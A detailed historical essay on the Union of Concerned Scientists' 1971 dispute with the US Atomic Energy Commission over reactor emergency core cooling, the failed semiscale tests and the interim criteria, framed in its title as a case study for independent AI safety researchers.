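# The Union of Concerned Scientists' challenge to US reactor safety regulators in the 1970s, and what it offers independent AI safety researchers

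## Reactors, emergency cooling and the Atomic Energy Commission before 1970

In 1971 a few physicists and an economist in Cambridge, Massachusetts, disputed the US government's claim that a nuclear reactor could safely survive a broken cooling pipe. They worked through the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that grew out of protests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. They were challenging the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until January 1975. They disagreed with it about the emergency core cooling system (ECCS), the pumps, tanks and pipes that put water back into a reactor after a leak has drained it. The dispute led to a long public hearing and exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts. A stricter rule followed in December 1973.

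Independent researchers who examine AI developers in 2026 also have to judge safety claims about a technology whose builders hold most of the evidence, so the UCS case may be useful to them. Whether it is depends a good deal on what the AEC knew, what it had never tested, and where an outsider could get a hearing. Most of these conditions developed before anyone at UCS had studied reactors.

### Heat that does not switch off

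A nuclear power plant uses heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam. The fuel is ceramic pellets of uranium oxide inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Water flows between the tubes at high pressure and carries the heat away. In *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel describe a typical plant that produces a billion watts of electricity. It holds about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of fuel rods, with pellet centres at roughly 4,000°F and cladding at about 600°F. The cladding stays that cool only while water keeps flowing past it.

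The chain reaction is easy to stop. Control rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons, which ends fission. Losing the water also stops it, because these reactors need water to slow their neutrons down. But the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, keep giving off heat as they decay, and control rods can't stop that. J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the AEC's successor agency, who had full access to the AEC's records, puts the decay heat at the moment of shutdown at about 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power (*Containing the Atom*, 1992). For a core producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, which yields about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, that is 210 megawatts.

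It then falls quickly, and after that slowly. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out a rule of thumb in the 1940s that textbooks still use:

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a 3,000-megawatt core after a year at full power, the rule gives:

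| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |

That one percent, 32 megawatts, is enough to boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second, or some 50 tonnes an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the heat stays in the fuel.

### From a broken pipe to a molten core

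Designers' worst case was a loss-of-coolant accident in which the largest pipe feeding the core breaks in two and water pours from both broken ends. In a pressurized-water reactor, one of the two main commercial types, the accident has three stages if the safety systems work.

The first stage is blowdown. The water in the reactor is far hotter than its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because of the pressure. When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam, and the mixture rushes out in well under a minute. Heat stored in the fuel pellets then flows into the cladding, which has nothing to cool it.

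During refill, tanks and pumps push emergency water into the reactor vessel. The water has to fill the space below the fuel before it reaches the rods, which sit in steam and keep heating up in the meantime.

The reflood stage saves the core, as water rises through the fuel and cools the rods from the bottom up. Primack and von Hippel give the emergency system about a minute to reach this stage before the cladding overheats and ruptures. Boiling-water reactors, the other main type, also have sprays that wet the fuel from above.

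Hot zirconium leaves less time for emergency cooling to work because it reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, as well as hydrogen, which can burn or explode. It also makes the cladding brittle. If the cladding shatters, the rods collapse into a heap, and water may no longer get between them. This can begin far below zirconium's melting point of about 3,600°F, so a core can become uncoolable well before any metal melts. Walker recounts that in February 1968 Joseph Lieberman, who ran the AEC's safety research, told colleagues that for this reason the safety margin of existing designs was "not large, at best".

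If reflooding fails, the fuel melts. By Primack and von Hippel's account, the core begins to slump within minutes, melts through the six-inch steel vessel within an hour, and within about a day goes through the concrete floor of the containment building, the large steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material in. Engineers joked that the molten mass would be heading for China, so the scenario became known as the "China syndrome". These times were calculated, as nobody had observed a large power reactor melting.

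### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to keep building nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of that power. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these functions proved incompatible within one agency, and that putting weapons and promotion first gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. Commissioner Willard Libby expressed the prevailing mood in 1955 when he warned that the main danger was that needless regulation might kill nuclear power before it got started.

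Five commissioners led the Atomic Energy Commission. Under them, a regulatory staff headed by Harold Price, a lawyer, reviewed every application to build or run a reactor. A utility needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later, so it could start building before anyone had answered all the safety questions. This suited a young technology, but it also meant that doubts could arise after much of the plant had been built.

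A second review came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of fifteen outside experts, most from universities and national laboratories. Congress gave the committee a statutory role in 1957, after the AEC approved a novel reactor near Detroit despite the committee's reservations. The ACRS chose its own agenda and published its recommendations on licences. Its members favoured nuclear power too, but had much less institutional stake in its rapid growth, and they asked questions that annoyed the industry.

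A three-member licensing board, usually one hearing examiner and two technical experts, then held a public hearing. Every construction permit required a hearing, but an operating licence required one only if the commissioners ordered it, for instance because members of the public had asked. An outsider could make a "limited appearance" by submitting a statement, or join the case as a full party, called an intervenor, and take part in proceedings that could last for months.

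Intervenors had poor odds at these hearings. The regulatory staff and the utility settled their differences beforehand, and no utility went to a hearing against the staff's opposition, so an intervenor faced both the regulator and the company arguing for the permit. The commissioners appointed the board and could review its decision, after which the last resort was a federal court. Still, the hearings gave outsiders a formal way to put objections on a public record, which they had for few other technologies.

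### The 1957 accident study and its unpublished update

The most frightening estimates in the debate came from the AEC itself. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote a report for the AEC, WASH-740, on what the worst conceivable reactor accident might do. Congress wanted the answer because it was drafting the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover part of the liability for such an accident. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), WASH-740 estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both emergency cooling and containment failed. The AEC called such an accident exceedingly improbable, with a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year, a figure based on a poll of experts.

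In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for an update of the 1957 study. Some AEC officials hoped that better engineering would lower the estimates. But reactors had grown beyond the 500 megawatts (thermal) used in the study, and bigger cores hold more fission products. Brookhaven's team declined to count on safety systems because its assignment was the worst case, and one early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualty figures. In its draft figures, which it meant to publish separately, an accident still contaminated 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and caused $17 billion in damage.

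Estimating the probability of a catastrophe did not help regulators either. A contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, studied about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This was an upper bound based on little data, and the firm believed the true figure was lower. Wellock points out that, taken at face value, the bound would allow two disasters a year among a thousand reactors. A second method relied on expert judgment and gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff found the estimates useless, which seems fair.

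The AEC now needed a frightening worst case to persuade Congress to renew Price-Anderson, but it did not want the public to read one. Commissioner John Palfrey at first urged the AEC to publish its new study. He thought it looked bad to call the risk small enough to impose on city populations but too large for the manufacturers to carry. He lost the argument and then went along with the decision not to publish. In June 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957, but it gave no numbers. When David Pesonen, a Californian campaigner against a proposed reactor, asked for the new study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

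Walker calls the decision to suppress the estimates "inept as well as ill-advised", though he thinks scientists lost little by it, since the drafts contained no real breakthrough. He seems right about the science, but many people knew about the work, and by October 1965 Pesonen had accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. The suppression also left the 1957 report as the only official public estimate, and that report covered a reactor a sixth the size of those that utilities would soon build. Anyone who wanted a current figure had to extrapolate, as UCS later did.

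### How the burden moved to emergency cooling

Until the mid-1960s, experts expected the containment building to hold even if everything else failed. If the core of a small reactor melted through its vessel, they expected the building to keep most of the radioactive material inside.

That answer did not hold for larger reactors, because decay heat rises with power and vendors, the companies that designed and sold reactors, did not enlarge their containment buildings to match. In the summer of 1966 the ACRS was reviewing two applications: a third unit at Dresden, Illinois, from General Electric, and a second at Indian Point, New York, from Westinghouse. The new Indian Point unit would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, about three times as much as the existing one. Members asked what a molten core would do to such a plant, and neither vendor had a satisfactory answer. Westinghouse offered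 a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not claim it was proven. In practice, both companies relied on keeping the core from melting, and both agreed to strengthen the emergency cooling.

The ACRS approved the two plants and drafted a letter that August calling for more reliable emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core if the cooling failed. The commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, worried about harm to the industry and proposed a task force instead. Some ACRS members protested that their votes for the two plants had depended on the letter going out, but the committee agreed to withhold it.

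William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force. Of its other members, six came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the ACRS that this mix might make the report too optimistic. In its October 1967 report, the task force wrote that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that containment would hold. No official source had admitted this in public before. The task force nevertheless placed "sufficient reliance" on existing cooling systems to prevent a melt, and suggested only a small effort on designs that could survive one. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

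General Electric made a serious case for this approach. It argued that a cooling system with enough redundancy would make melting so unlikely that designers could stop planning for it, and that money spent on cooling bought more safety than money spent on stronger containment shells. Clifford Beck, the regulatory staff's senior technical man, answered that the company was missing the value of "independent lines of defence which differ in nature and in objective". The main question is whether one can trust an estimate of a system's reliability when the system has never faced a real accident. A second pump of the same design may fail for the same reason as the first, but a containment shell that does not depend on the pumps protects people even if the engineers have misjudged them.

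Beck won part of the argument, since the AEC did not relax containment requirements in exchange for better cooling. But Wellock compares two drafts of the AEC's general design criteria to show how much less the agency came to expect of containment. The 1965 draft required containment to stay intact even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later concluded that the AEC could no longer argue that a catastrophe like the one in WASH-740 was impossible, and had to argue that it was very improbable.

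Reactor safety therefore now depended on the ECCS, and the evidence for it was thin. The regulatory staff told the ACRS that "existing test data fall short" of showing that the systems would work, but it kept recommending construction permits because it judged the designs conservative. Some older plants already in operation had virtually no emergency cooling, and the staff advised their owners to study the matter as a top priority.

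### Why the tests came late

The AEC planned to get the evidence by deliberately breaking a pipe in a test reactor and observing what happened. It was building the reactor, called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor, at its test site in Idaho. Reeder and Berta, in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*, describe it as a 50-megawatt (thermal) scale model of a pressurized-water plant.

The LOFT reactor was repeatedly delayed. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have it ready by 1965. By January 1964 it expected to finish the reactor in July 1966 and run the main accident test by the winter of 1968. By mid-1965 the test had slipped to April 1969. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose from watching an accident take its course to finding out whether emergency cooling could stop one. The change made sense after the China syndrome debate, but the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. By early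 1970 the nuclear tests were due in late 1974. When the accident test finally took place, Time reported critics' point that 27 years of atomic power had passed without a real test of a core cooling system.

Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division from the mid-1960s, blamed the delays on the contractor, the Phillips Petroleum Company, which he said was weakly managed and had failed to hire the engineers it needed. According to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, scientists there thought Shaw had caused the delays himself. He had stopped work when the project was about ten percent complete so that it could restart under strict quality standards. Shaw came from Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear navy, and the scientists asked why rules for protecting a submarine crew should govern a short experiment. Shaw replied, with some justification,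 that a cheap valve failing at the wrong moment could ruin the data. Walker accepts both that Phillips performed badly and that Shaw's standards added delay and cost.

Money was also short, because the Vietnam War and the Johnson administration's social programmes had squeezed the federal budget. The Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why spending on safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had already judged safe. The AEC answered that it had granted permits to build, not licences to operate, and that many safety issues still had to be resolved before a substantial number of the plants could run. The Bureau kept the research funding roughly level, without the increases the AEC wanted.

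Shaw then had to divide the money, and his priority was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted it badly. Utilities were buying light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind, but spending on safety research for them fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Researchers in Idaho lost their jobs and some tests stopped.

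Robert Gillette, a reporter for the journal *Science*, described this in 1972 as a diversion of safety money. Thomas Cochran, in a study of the breeder programme, repeats an estimate that many of the AEC's general reactor and safety programmes had been redirected to solving the breeder's problems, in addition to the $682 million that the breeder officially cost from 1969 through 1972. Walker puts more weight on the Bureau's limits and the orders Shaw received from above, but he also writes that Shaw chose to cut light-water research so that breeder work could go ahead, and that the commissioners backed him.

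Judging by Walker's own figures, the two versions seem closer than they sound. Breeder safety research cost $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970, while light-water research had lost at least $7 million a year. The categories may not match exactly, but the breeder could account for most of the loss. Tight budgets explain why there was no new money, but not why funding was taken from research on reactors already under construction rather than from the breeder, which was still being designed.

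No one with power was pressing hard for the results either. The vendors thought their designs were safe and much of the research was unnecessary; one industry representative complained that pipes did not fail in instantaneous double-ended breaks. The commissioners treated the work as useful but not urgent. The ACRS had been pressing since the early 1960s, when one of its members, Theos Thompson, called the research programme "approximately ten years behind the times", but it could only advise and had no control over budgets.

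In the meantime, the case that emergency cooling would work rested on computer codes, programs that predict temperatures and water flow in an accident. Researchers in Idaho had developed early versions from small experiments, and LOFT was supposed to check them. With LOFT years away, the closest thing to a test of the whole process was Semiscale, a rig with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Its first trials of emergency cooling, in November and December 1970, did not go as the codes had predicted.

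## The failed tests and the interim criteria, November 1970 to June 1971

Engineers in Idaho had used the semiscale rig since 1965 to study blowdown, the violent loss of water after a pipe break. In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over most of the work from Phillips Petroleum, ran four tests of emergency cooling on the rig. In each, its engineers heated the model core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Walker reports that about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the company told the AEC that its preliminary analysis showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

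In the summer of 1970, experiments in Idaho and elsewhere had already suggested that after a loss of coolant, a core might get hotter than expected and emergency water might reflood it more slowly. Those results only narrowed the expected margin, but the new tests raised the possibility that the water would not reach the core at all.

### Where the water went

Test 845 was the first run on the rig to include emergency water, according to Aerojet Nuclear Company's *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*. It was meant to provide initial information on whether the water would be available to a heated core. Olson's *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (1972) describes three later runs, Tests 848 to 850, which the engineers designed partly to find out why the water kept leaving. They injected emergency water in the first two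 but not the third, for comparison.

The break was in the inlet pipe, which carries cooler water into the reactor vessel. A pressurized tank fed emergency water into the space beneath the core. As the pressure in the vessel collapsed, steam flowed backwards through the core towards the break. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, the steam swept most of the emergency water out with it, and only a small part fell to the bottom of the vessel. When the steam slowed, water collected there until it blocked the steam's path to the break. Pressure then repeatedly built up and escaped. Olson calls this "chugging" and concludes that it eventually threw essentially all the water out of the vessel.

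The space below the core never held more than about 75 pounds of water, too little to reach the bottom of the rods. Cladding temperatures changed in much the same way with emergency water as without it.

The failed tests are weaker evidence about power reactors than they seem. The rig's core was one-sixteenth as long as a real one, and the rig had a single coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four. With one loop, emergency water was more likely to run straight out of the break because it had no unbroken loop to carry it to the core. Olson calls any direct extrapolation to a reactor "invalid" and adds that the rig's parts, which were not built as scale models, had names like "core" and "steam generator" largely out of habit.

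Later work bears out some of this caution. Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues (1974), in *ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry*, analysed tests on a rebuilt rig that had one complete loop and a simplified second one for the break. When the engineers injected water directly beneath the core, as they had in the single-loop tests, it stayed there. The rig's small size also exaggerated the effect of hot vessel walls, which turn incoming water to steam that holds back the water behind it. The rig had about ten times as much wall surface for its volume as a reactor does. But even on the better rig, little of the water that came in through the pipes got down towards the core before blowdown ended.

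The tests cast more doubt on the computer codes, which had failed to predict what happened in an apparatus much simpler than a reactor. One scientist who worked on the experiments said he was fairly sure that a core could be flooded, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". That seems the right reading of the tests. The AEC could fairly say that the rig was too unlike a reactor for its failure to prove the cooling systems inadequate, but for the same reason a success would not have proved them adequate. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, a short history of the rig, records that engineers revised the assumed safety margins downward.

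### Oak Ridge's fuel rods

The second set of bad results concerned the fuel. Even if emergency water reached the core, it could cool the fuel rods only if it still had room to flow between them. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had been heating rods to see how the cladding failed, and in early 1971 they reported two problems.

One problem was swelling. A fuel rod contains gas under pressure, so when the cladding gets hot and soft, it balloons outward and narrows the channels that the water flows through. Industry experiments had indicated that rods would swell by no more than 60 percent, but Oak Ridge found that the swelling might exceed 100 percent.

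The other was the brittleness that develops when hot zirconium reacts with steam. Vendors claimed that the cladding would not fail as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. Oak Ridge found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. The damage depended on both temperature and time, so a temperature limit alone could not guarantee that the cladding would stay sound.

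Walker points out that embrittlement did not look like a major problem if the core cooled promptly. But the semiscale tests had just cast doubt on whether the emergency system would cool it promptly. The two problems also made each other worse, because slower cooling gives the cladding more time to swell and turn brittle, and swollen or broken cladding makes cooling harder.

The AEC cancelled its funding for the Oak Ridge experiments in June 1971, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, wrote back, "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work". Despite the suspicious timing, the cancellation may not have been a reprisal for unwelcome findings, because the AEC was short of money for this kind of research throughout the period.

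### Keeping the results quiet

The Idaho results reached the regulatory staff at a bad time. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was already rebuking the AEC for slow licensing, parts of the country were short of generating capacity, and intervenors had begun to raise emergency cooling at hearings. Five plant applications were ready for a decision, and dozens more were waiting. In March 1971 Harold Price, who headed the staff, told the ACRS that his people were unsure of their position. They doubted they could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the cooling systems in several of these plants were adequate.

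Price had set up a task force of senior staff earlier that year to review open safety questions. Its chairman was Stephen Hanauer, Price's technical adviser, who had been a professor of nuclear engineering and a chairman of the ACRS. Price now told the task force to give priority to the methods that vendors used to predict emergency cooling performance, and to draft a white paper within a month. He wanted no public discussion of the tests until he had that paper.

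Hanauer soon found that the AEC was losing the means to answer his questions. On 22 March he met Andrew Pressesky, who managed nuclear safety work in Milton Shaw's reactor development division. Pressesky told him that eight of the twelve researchers on the LOFT support work in Idaho would lose their jobs by the end of June unless more money came. The engineers had also taken the semiscale rig apart to build a better one, and had no money to put it back together. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?", and Pressesky told him about the Oak Ridge fuel rods.

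Rumours had been going around since mid-February, when a researcher at a safety meeting mentioned budget cuts and asked industry for help. The AEC still did not tell the Joint Committee, although the law required it to keep the committee fully informed. Two committee members then heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. On 27 April the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, hurriedly wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, that the margins in emergency cooling "may not be as large as those predicted previously". He warned that some licences would be late.

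The committee released the letter, and both critics and industry demanded details. If the AEC said nothing, one industry official asked, "how can we tell the public and our customers what is going on"? On 13 May AEC officials appeared before the committee to ask for more research money. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, conceded that if the test results had been better, "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money". The *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page on 26 May, about three months after Idaho Nuclear had reported them to the AEC.

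The AEC's press release the next day fairly pointed out that a loss-of-coolant accident was very unlikely, that a reactor had many other safety systems, and that the rig was not an accurate model of a plant. These points would have been more persuasive in February. Some opponents wanted all eleven operating nuclear plants shut down until the question was settled. President Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, who was friendly to the AEC, told Seaborg that the affair raised doubts about the whole safety research programme. Walker observes that the affair reversed the budget office's old question, so that informed people now asked why the AEC was licensing reactors when it still needed the research.

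Seaborg telephoned the budget office, which he had never done before on this subject, and asked it to restore money for research on water-cooled reactors. The office reluctantly offered $2 million. Kavanagh thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

### What the interim criteria required

The AEC already had a rule on emergency cooling, but it contained no numerical requirements. General Design Criterion 35, which the Commission adopted on 20 February 1971, required a system "to provide abundant emergency core cooling", as quoted in a federal court opinion printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). The Idaho and Oak Ridge results made it necessary to define "abundant".

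Hanauer's task force could not do this in a month. With help from Idaho Nuclear, it went through the computer codes and the calculations behind existing designs. Most members concluded that the designs were generally conservative, but others thought the codes unproven on important points. The commissioners decided not to wait for a final report. They met with the staff several times in early June, worked from the task force's preliminary findings, and announced interim criteria on 19 June. The formal policy statement followed on 29 June and took effect at once. It set four conditions that a plant had to meet, by calculation, for a loss-of-coolant accident:

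1. The cladding must not get hotter than 2,300°F.
2. No more than 1 percent of the cladding may react chemically with water or steam.
3. The emergency system must cool the cladding before it becomes too brittle, while the core still has a shape that water can cool.
4. The system must then keep removing decay heat for as long as the fuel's long-lived radioactivity requires.

The 2,300°F limit was 400 degrees below the figure that vendors had defended. It fell between Oak Ridge's two temperatures but was well above the lower one, so cladding could stay within the limit and still become brittle if it stayed hot long enough. The third condition was meant to cover this, but it gave no time or temperature at which the cladding became too brittle. UCS attacked it as vague that autumn.

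The criteria also required vendors to treat all emergency water injected during blowdown as lost, which came to between a quarter and a third of the total supply. The rest would enter the vessel after the pressure had fallen. For the blowdown period, then, the AEC accepted the semiscale result, despite having publicly called the rig unrealistic. This was a cautious choice, and it fits well with Hanson and colleagues' later finding that little water got down towards the core during blowdown.

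The policy statement also listed the calculation methods the AEC would accept. Operators of newer plants had three months to submit an analysis. Operators of plants licensed before 1968, whose emergency cooling was rudimentary, had until July 1974 to make improvements. The plants with the weakest cooling therefore got the most time, which may be easier to defend because they were generally smaller and their containment buildings had a better chance of holding a melted core.

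Some plants could comply quickly only by running at reduced power (derating), though the criteria did not order any plant to do so. Running a reactor at lower power leaves less heat in the fuel, which lowers the calculated peak temperature. Walker gives estimated power reductions of 7 or 8 percent for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, and 2 percent for Indian Point's second unit and the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. Other plants might have to refuel more often. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* wrote that the prospect of derating "sent a shock wave through the industry".

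*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, by contrast, says that every reactor already operating or up for licensing could satisfy the criteria, which it calls remarkably convenient for the industry. The two accounts are compatible if a plant could satisfy the criteria by giving up a few percent of its power. That was a real cost for a utility, but small compared with a shutdown or a redesign. Vendors' representatives did not find the criteria unreasonable, while Shaw complained that they were too strict.

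### The staff's reasons for confidence

The regulatory staff took the semiscale failure seriously, but did not think it showed a basic flaw in the designs. Emergency systems had improved a good deal since 1966, with more water, faster delivery, and more backup components. Other experiments, on core sprays and heat transfer from fuel to water, had roughly matched predictions, although by the autumn some staff experts were questioning the heat-transfer tests too.

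The staff also argued that its calculations were pessimistic. It assumed that the pipe would break completely in two, that no emergency water would reach the core during blowdown, and that every fuel rod would be as hot as the hottest. If each assumption makes the calculated accident worse than a real one, errors elsewhere in the calculation may not matter. This is a reasonable argument, and it may well have been right about most plants, but it depends on knowing which assumptions are pessimistic. The assumption that no emergency water would reach the core was in the criteria only because an experiment had just surprised the people who ran it.

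The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) took a middle position. Its members told the commissioners on 17 June that the draft was satisfactory to release but was "an interim solution only", according to the committee's *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (January 1972). They wanted more experiments and better cooling systems, and asked the Commission to say so publicly. They also thought the upheaval of the past few months had done more good than harm, because people were finally working on the problem. In the same report, the committee judged that some provisions were clearly conservative, that others "may not be conservative", and that together they were good enough for interim use.

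A member of the regulatory staff told a reporter for *Science* that until the research was finished, the AEC would have to make decisions "with a certain lesser degree of cheerfulness, or confidence". In public, Price said that nobody could guarantee absolute safety, but he was confident the cooling systems would work adequately.

### Why the Commission hurried

The Commission's official reason for acting at once was to put into effect standards based on new information, including the semiscale tests. Walker concludes that the Commission moved so quickly "primarily for political reasons", and he documents several.

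More than fifty plant applications were under review, and the AEC wanted to limit the delays. It drew its three-member licensing boards from a pool of twenty-nine people, who were due to meet in late June. If they doubted emergency cooling, they could hold up plants one by one. Seaborg spoke of "an immediate problem to solve with respect to the attitudes of licensing boards". The AEC also wanted to have a position by 22 June, three days after the announcement, when the Joint Committee was to open hearings on licensing.

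Meanwhile, Nixon was preparing an energy programme centred on the breeder reactor, partly in the hope of winning over Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman whose help he needed to reorganise the government. At a cabinet meeting on 13 April he asked about reactor safety, and Seaborg assured him that the chance of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". Hanauer's task force had been at work for weeks by then, and Seaborg would not send his letter to Pastore for another two weeks. Nixon announced his programme on 4 June. After CBS News contrasted his support for the breeder with critics' complaints about the semiscale tests, White House officials worried that the dispute would damage the plan.

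Walker argues that the Commission could have waited for more test data if safety had been its main concern. This part of his case is not very convincing, because eleven plants were running and the LOFT experiments were more than three years away, so a regulator worried only about safety might also have wanted a provisional limit quickly. The months of secrecy, the dates of the meetings and Seaborg's own remark support his case better. They do not show that the limits were wrong, and the staff seems to have believed in them. But the schedule came from the licensing calendar and the White House, and it left the task force no time to finish its work. The commissioners adopted the criteria without the documentation that would have let an outsider check why 2,300°F was safe.

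## How the Union of Concerned Scientists built its case, April to December 1971

Daniel Ford came to reactor safety through a study of electricity costs. After earning an economics degree at Harvard in 1970, he stayed on at the Harvard Economic Research Project to compare ways of generating power. Most plants then under construction were nuclear, so he read up on reactors. On 23 April 1971, two months before the AEC announced its interim criteria, the *Federal Register*, the government's journal of official notices, published a notice that the Boston Edison Company wanted a licence to run the new Pilgrim nuclear plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. The public had thirty days to ask for a hearing.

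No newspaper had reported this. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Ford wrote to the Boston papers, and the *Boston Globe* ran a brief article that left out the deadline. After several telephone calls, he got the editor to print his letter days before the deadline.

The official review was nearly over by then. Boston Edison had held a construction permit for Pilgrim since August 1968 and had applied to operate the plant in January 1970, with a five-volume safety analysis, according to the federal court opinion on Pilgrim's licence, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1974). The regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had both reviewed the analysis and asked for more information. The committee finished its review at the start of April. Boston Edison wanted to run the reactor at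 up to 1,998 megawatts of heat (ACRS, *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station*, 1971). That is about four times the power of the reactor in the AEC's 1957 accident study.

### The people

A reporter put Ford in touch with James MacKenzie, a young physicist who chaired UCS and had left MIT to work full time for the Audubon Society, a conservation group. UCS had formed in response to the "March 4 movement", the 1969 protests at MIT. The student organisers wanted scientists to speak out against the harmful uses of their work in the Vietnam War and the arms race. UCS members had since written popular explanations of the technical case against new missile systems and against chemical and biological weapons, and in the spring of 1971 they were finishing a study of Boston's air pollution. They were practised at explaining technical objections to the public but knew very little about reactors.

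Ford told the scientists that the ACRS thought Pilgrim would release too much radioactivity into the air in normal operation, and he questioned whether such a large reactor should be so close to Boston. He did not mention emergency cooling. The scientists agreed that both concerns were worth pursuing. Hours before the deadline, they filed a joint petition with the Sierra Club that could commit them to months of hearings, and they asked Ford to organise their case.

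Other citizens' groups had been fighting reactors for a couple of years, mainly over small routine releases of radioactivity and the warm water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers. They had won some concessions on both. The AEC proposed tighter limits on releases in June 1971, and utilities began to install cooling towers and ponds. Many of these groups were most afraid of a large accident, but Primack and von Hippel write that the groups had been unable to find a respectable technical basis for that fear.

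Businessmen for the Public Interest, a Chicago group that was supporting interventions against reactors around Lake Michigan, told UCS about the failed semiscale tests in Idaho. Ford and MacKenzie then set out to learn what emergency cooling was for, with two other UCS members, Henry Kendall and Ian Forbes.

Kendall became the group's main technical expert. He was an experimental physicist at MIT, had inherited money, and for some years belonged to Jason, a small group of scientists who advised the Defense Department. He later admitted that when UCS published its first report, he was unsure of even the most basic differences between the two main types of water-cooled reactor. Forbes, the only nuclear engineer of the four, left after that report because he had to return to full-time teaching at Lowell Technological Institute. Two physicists and an economist therefore wrote the more technical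 critique that followed.

The group got its documents by asking for them. An MIT physicist visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 1971 picked up a batch at Ford's request. Ford collected more in July at AEC headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, where he had gone as a consultant on environmental economics. The papers were not secret, since the government had declassified the civilian reactor programme years before, but few people outside the field had seen them. Money was harder to find. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society covered the costs, and Ford and Kendall raised much of the $200,000 or so that they had spent by about the end of 1973. Scientific societies contributed little.

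### The July report

UCS presented its first report at a press conference in July 1971, a few weeks after the interim criteria came out. The NBC and CBS evening news covered it that night. In the report, the four argued that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" after a loss-of-coolant accident. They criticised the AEC for starting to build nuclear plants on a large scale before establishing that they were safe. They asked it to stop issuing operating licences until it had settled the question, and wanted "a qualified, independent group" to assess the danger from plants already running.

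Walker writes that the report "provided no new information", though he grants that it explained the problem simply enough for reporters, and perhaps the public, to follow. He also refers to the "alarmist language" of this report and the October critique. Primack and von Hippel, physicists who held up UCS's work as an example to other scientists, give the report more credit. They call it the first discussion of the tests that a layman could follow, but they too say that it took no great expertise to point to a failed test and cite an old AEC study.

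Walker seems right about the words "likely to fail". The semiscale engineers warned against applying their result directly to a reactor. UCS could have said that nobody had shown emergency cooling would work. The evidence fully supported that claim, but not a prediction that the systems would probably fail.

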